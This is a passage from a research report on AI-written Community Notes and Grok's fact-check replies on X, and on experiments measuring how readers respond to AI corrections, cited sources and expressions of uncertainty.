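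An AI model sorted the suggestions by purpose. Of these, 40% disputed a claim or interpretation in the draft, 21% said the note wasn't needed or commented on X's rules, 16% asked for more context and 7% criticised the sources. One contributor wrote that a video dated from October 2024, not 2026, and named the person who had filmed it. Another objected that a table visible in a picture wasn't enough to date the picture when none of the cited sources showed it. The Screenshot Rejector is meant to catch the fault described in the second comment.

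Grok adopted 38% of suggestions that criticized sources but only 1% of those that mainly expressed a value judgement. Nearly half of all suggestions contained nothing anyone could check.

The final versions had higher helpfulness scores than the first drafts. De and colleagues compared 285 pairs of successive versions in which Grok had adopted at least one suggestion. Scores rose by about 0.085 more when an adopted suggestion had disputed a claim. Criticisms of sources had no significant effect, nor did it matter whether a suggestion could be verified. This fits Li and Bakker's finding that extra links didn't improve the ratings of AI notes. Raters seem to care more about what a note claims than about how many sources it has, as long as it has one. However, a higher score doesn't prove that a disputed claim was false or that the new version was right.

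Only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached Helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes from the same period. The low rate is weak evidence about their accuracy, because the median collaborative note had five raters, about half the number a note usually needs to become Helpful. Ratings also start over with each revision, and only 41% of the people who rated a first version rated the second. Contributors may also have used the feature for harder posts, since 76.5% of the posts had no other note.

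### Grok's direct replies

Users can also ask Grok about a post and get a public reply. These replies don't have to include a link, and nobody has to approve them before they appear. *@Grok Is This True?* reports that requests for fact-checks made up 7.6% of all interactions with Grok and a similar bot, Perplexity, on X between February and September 2025.

Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, sampled such requests from January and February 2026. Grok's median response time was 59 seconds. Of its answers, 30.4% named a source or gave a link, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% offered no support. Of 24,439 posts, Grok judged 40.0% true and 37.9% false, gave a mixed answer on 20.0% and declined to judge 2.1%. Claude classified these answers, and two human coders each agreed with it on 74% of a sample of 100. Most of the disagreements were about which answers counted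 as mixed.

Grok declined less often than Li and Bakker's note writer, which found insufficient evidence for 6.9% of posts. The two rates aren't fully comparable, because Grok can express doubt in a mixed answer and the note writer can't. Grok can also tell a user that a post is true, whereas a note writer wouldn't write a note.

Two checks give some idea of Grok's accuracy. Wack and Warren had Perplexity judge a sample of the same posts. Where Perplexity could reach a verdict, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. If Perplexity was right whenever the two disagreed, up to a fifth of Grok's corrections in the sample may have been wrong. Wack and Warren also cite Renault and colleagues' study of 188 posts, in which an earlier version, Grok 3, agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the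 time, so low agreement with them doesn't necessarily mean Grok was wrong.

Comparing notes with Grok's replies is difficult because they rarely cover the same posts. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs found limited overlap in *Asking Grok* (2026), and only 3.3% of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample had a visible note. Those notes typically appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. In Li and Bakker's data, 2.6% of human notes linked to Grok. Such a link meets the requirement that a note include one, but it replaces an original source with a model's answer.

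### Helpful ratings and truth

Raters do stop some confidently wrong notes. CJR describes one AI draft they rejected, which said that an incident "occurred on September 9, 2025, after Trump's presidency ended in January 2021". The draft attributed this to ABC News and apparently did not account for Trump being president again. But a wrong note can do harm even if it never reaches Helpful status, as the draft about the Boston protest showed.

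Wack and Warren's figures for notes in general suggest that ratings filter out false corrections more often than valid ones, but not all the false ones. Contributors had written notes calling the post misleading on 10.0% of the posts that Grok judged true and 25.4% of those it judged false. Visible notes appeared on only 1.6% and 7.0%. Posts that Grok judged true therefore made up about 29% of the posts with such a note, but only 19% of those with a visible one. Of the visible notes on these "true" posts, 37% addressed context or side issues without disputing the main claim, so about 12% of all visible notes directly contradicted Grok's verdict. Some of these conflicts are presumably Grok's errors.

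Many good notes also never become Helpful. In June 2026, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings, so they had almost no chance of becoming Helpful whether they were true or not. Others fail because only one political camp likes them, or because they are accurate but respond to a joke.

A 2024 study by Allen and colleagues, which Miller and colleagues cite, measured accuracy more directly and found that 97% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. Wu and colleagues reported a lower figure for Helpful health notes, but they measured faithfulness to sources, so the two results are compatible. Both studies concern notes written by people.

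For AI writers, the ratings may be an even weaker guide to truth. The Community Writer learns from past ratings, selects drafts that other models predict raters will like, and deletes notes that are rated badly. X gives successful writers larger quotas. This should increase the number of true notes as long as raters can recognise an error, but it could also favour a wrong note that is plausible, neutral in tone and linked to a respectable page.

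### Separating the effects of the rules

None of these studies can show how many false corrections a particular rule prevented. Every AI writer on X has to include a link and keep its notes short, so there is no group of AI notes without links to compare with the rest. The rules also don't explain the large differences between writers, since all of them provided links. In Purnell's data, among notes that raters decided on, more than 86% from each of the seven busiest AI accounts ended up Helpful, compared with 32% and 46% for two other accounts.

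Comparisons with people or with Grok's replies don't solve the problem. Human notes without links come from different writers and often concern different posts. Grok's replies differ from AI notes in their sources, their length, the question they answer, and who decides whether the public sees them. Abstention is even harder to study because researchers usually can't see what a writer would have written if it hadn't abstained.

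X could test individual rules by applying them to random posts. The Community Writer already does something similar, since on a random 10% of posts it may submit a second note from the standard version of Grok. Switching off the Screenshot Rejector on random posts would show how it affects ratings, but would also send volunteers more bad notes.

A safer test would use the drafts that the system never submits, which numbered roughly 158,000 in the four main feeds in June 2026. Professional fact-checkers could judge a random sample without knowing which check had stopped each draft. Their judgments would show what share of the drafts stopped by each check were false corrections and what share were accurate, useful notes.

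## How do readers respond to cited corrections and to admitted uncertainty?

Raters help decide which notes X shows, but the harm a wrong note does depends on how readers respond to it. A false correction does little damage if readers ignore it, but if they believe it, they lose trust in something true. The harm of abstaining also depends on readers, because a post may look more or less credible when a fact-checker says nothing about it or admits to being unsure.

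### How much a wrong verdict changes belief

The best-known experiment used GPT-3.5, a model that is now very old. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants said which headlines they believed, and others said which they would share. One group saw no fact-checks, another saw GPT-3.5's opinion below every headline, a third could choose whether to open it, and a fourth, recruited a year later, saw fact-checks written by a person.

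GPT-3.5, which had no web search, called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It did much worse on the 20 true headlines. It called three true and four false, and was unsure about the other 13.

The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones. Seeing GPT-3.5's opinions lowered it by 4.5 percentage points, which could be chance, while seeing human fact-checks raised it by 18 points. The human fact-checks were much better advice, always right and never unsure, so this difference doesn't show that readers ignore advice from AI. Belief in the four true headlines that GPT-3.5 called false fell by about 13 points (95% confidence interval 7 to 19), but belief in the false headlines it rightly called false didn't fall significantly.

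A later experiment with a better model found that readers followed the model's verdicts whether they were right or wrong. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent…* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 Americans rated their trust in eight headlines from 1 to 5, discussed each headline with a GPT-5.1 chatbot that could search the web, and rated their trust again. The chatbot's replies began with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable" and nearly always cited sources. Its verdicts were right for 80% to 91% of headlines, depending on the experiment, the version of the chatbot and whether the headlines were true. The table shows the average change in trust.

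| Headline and verdict | First experiment (412 people) | Second experiment (293 people) |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True headline, "unverifiable" | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False headline, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False headline, "unverifiable" | −0.49 | −0.66 |

A false correction lowered trust slightly more than a valid one, perhaps because people trusted the true headlines more to begin with. By this measure, a false correction is about 1.2 times as bad as a missing one. Anyone who considers it ten times as bad must be counting other harms, such as damage to someone's reputation. The figures are rough because nobody rated the headlines twice without the chatbot, so some of the change may come from being asked again.

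Readers' politics made little difference to how much the chatbot influenced them. One version of the chatbot searched left-leaning outlets and expressed left-leaning views, and the other searched right-leaning outlets and expressed right-leaning views. People could usually tell which way a chatbot leaned, but this hardly affected how much their trust in headlines changed. The main exception was that true headlines favouring the side a reader opposed gained less trust when the chatbot also seemed politically distant from that reader.

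### Links raise trust, but few readers open them

Nearly all of GPT-5.1's replies cited sources, so that experiment can't show what the sources contributed. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested this by showing the same AI search answers with and without links, as part of an experiment with 4,927 Americans. People trusted the answers with links more and were more willing to share them. Broken or invented links had the same effect as valid ones.

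Visibly irrelevant links are less persuasive. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 303 participants in which some of a chatbot's answers had relevant or random links attached. Participants trusted answers with links more than answers without, but random links raised trust less than relevant ones. Five links had no more effect than one. Participants checked the links, by moving the mouse over one to see its address, for only 193 of 1,976 answers. When they checked random links, they trusted the answer no more than if it had no links.

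### Do sources help readers catch errors?

Higher trust is harmful only if readers also accept more wrong answers. Two experiments measured whether they do. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) asked 308 people eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers. Participants saw an AI answer to each question, and half of these answers were right. The answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) had 80 people judge claims written to fool readers. Some participants saw Wikipedia passages, some saw GPT-3.5's explanation of why the claim was true or false, and some saw both.

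| What readers saw | Readers right when the AI was right | Readers right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Kim and colleagues** | | |
| Answer only | 67% | 22% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 17% |
| Answer and links | 73% | 32% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 80% | 23% |
| **Si and colleagues** | | |
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
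| AI arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

In both experiments, explanations helped readers when the AI was right and misled them when it was wrong. Links partly offset the misleading effect. In the first experiment, a wrong answer with an explanation and links misled about as many people as a wrong answer alone, while adding both to a right answer produced a 13-point gain. On these figures, a cited explanation is better than a bare verdict, but it doesn't help readers notice errors.

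One reason is that 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, participants got 37% of the answers right when they opened at least one link, compared with 24% when they ignored the links. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway. The linked pages were real and mostly accurate, so they usually gave readers a chance to discover the error. If a false correction relies on an outdated page, as in the PayPal example, opening the link may only make the reader more certain that the correction is right.

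Showing the passages beside the explanation didn't solve the problem either. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people who saw the passages and an explanation citing them were right about 43% of the claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong, compared with 54% for people who read the passages alone. With only 16 people per group, that difference is uncertain. Reading passages took longer, at 2.5 minutes per claim compared with one minute for an explanation.

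Some readers caught errors from the text alone because the explanation contradicted itself. GPT-3.5 labeled as false the claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation placed his death in Massachusetts and his grave in New York City. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people accepted 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it was consistent. A length limit that removes such details would also remove the contradictions that can alert readers to an error.

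People read evidence more often when it is easy to open. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess eight claims with help from Qwen 2.5 14B, a small open model. Everyone saw the model's verdict and a certainty score, and could open two evidence documents in the same window. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and the third saw neither. Participants then chose to use the AI's verdict or to "do more research".

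About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and three opened none. Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. If rejecting a wrong verdict counts as a good decision, 69% of their decisions were good. The type of explanation did not significantly affect how often they used the verdict, though people without an explanation opened more of the evidence.

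The researchers conclude that access to evidence let people judge the AI's output successfully. That is plausible, but every group had the same access, so the experiment can't measure its effect. Participants could also avoid a wrong verdict without knowing the right one by choosing to do more research.

For most readers, a visible source is mainly a reason to trust a correction. The source helps a minority catch an error, if they open the page and it contradicts the correction. A note on X puts its evidence behind a link, so a citation rule has to prevent most errors before publication.

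### What professional fact-checkers ask for

Fact-checkers want more detail than most readers use. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checking professionals from five continents. The fact-checkers wanted explanations that would let them repeat the check, with the model's reasoning, the specific evidence for it, and any uncertainty or missing information. Eldifrawi and colleagues, who designed their system partly around these interviews, add that fact-checkers prefer original documents to news reports about them, and want direct links and dates.

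For *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 fact-checkers about Community Notes and AI note writers. Many already used AI in their own work, and they saw a role for it in drafting notes, summarising contributions and finding existing fact-checks. But they worried about invented sources, bias and lack of local context, and many said AI shouldn't publish notes without human oversight. They also said short explanations in plain language can make complex information easier to understand.

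These are stated preferences, and neither study tested whether meeting them would prevent errors. Fact-checkers also have a stake in the outcome, since Meta has replaced its professional fact-checking partnerships in the United States with community notes. Experts and other readers may benefit from different things. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which written explanations helped ordinary people identify false information but didn't help journalists.

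Still, some of the requests address known faults. A date beside each source would make an outdated page easier to spot, and a quotation would show which passage the correction relies on. It is harder to judge whether showing uncertainty would help, because readers may react to it in unintended ways.

### Is "not enough evidence" different from silence?

In the 2023 headline experiment, one group saw no fact-checks. Among people who saw GPT-3.5's replies, belief in the two false headlines that received unsure replies was 9 points higher than in that group (95% confidence interval 2 to 16), and willingness to share them was 10 points higher. For the 13 true headlines, DeVerna and colleagues report no significant effect of unsure replies on belief.

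Two headlines are too few for a general conclusion, and the wording of the replies may have affected readers' responses. Many of GPT-3.5's unsure replies said that the story was possible but that the model had no information about it. A reader could take "possible" as mild support.

In both experiments by He and colleagues, GPT-5.1's explicit "Unverifiable" had the opposite effect on false headlines, lowering trust in them. In the first experiment, it lowered trust in true headlines by 0.63 points, which was more than it lowered trust in false ones. A false correction lowered trust in true headlines about one and a half times as much. In the second experiment, trust in true headlines rose slightly after an "Unverifiable" label. Some of these changes were not statistically significant.

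Other signs of uncertainty also make readers more cautious, whether or not the caution is justified. Li and Aral found that highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer lowered trust in it, even when the display also highlighted high-confidence parts. In the experiment with Qwen, people used 63% of the verdicts with high certainty scores and 47% of those with low ones, although the researchers had chosen claims so that certainty was unrelated to whether a verdict was right. Showing uncertainty therefore helps only if the system is less certain when it is wrong, which isn't true of many models.

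A missing warning can also mislead readers. He and colleagues cite earlier research on an "implied truth effect", in which people who see warnings on some false stories may assume that stories without a warning are true. The group without fact-checks in the 2023 experiment couldn't show this effect, because none of its headlines carried a warning. The effect may be weak on X, where most posts have no note.

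Publishing "not enough evidence" is therefore different from publishing nothing, but it isn't clear which is better. A vague reply may make a false claim more believable, and a blunt label may cast doubt on a true one. Until someone tests the alternative, silence is the more cautious default for a note writer that can't settle a claim. The test would randomly assign posts with unsettled claims either a clearly worded label or no label, in a feed where some other posts carry corrections.
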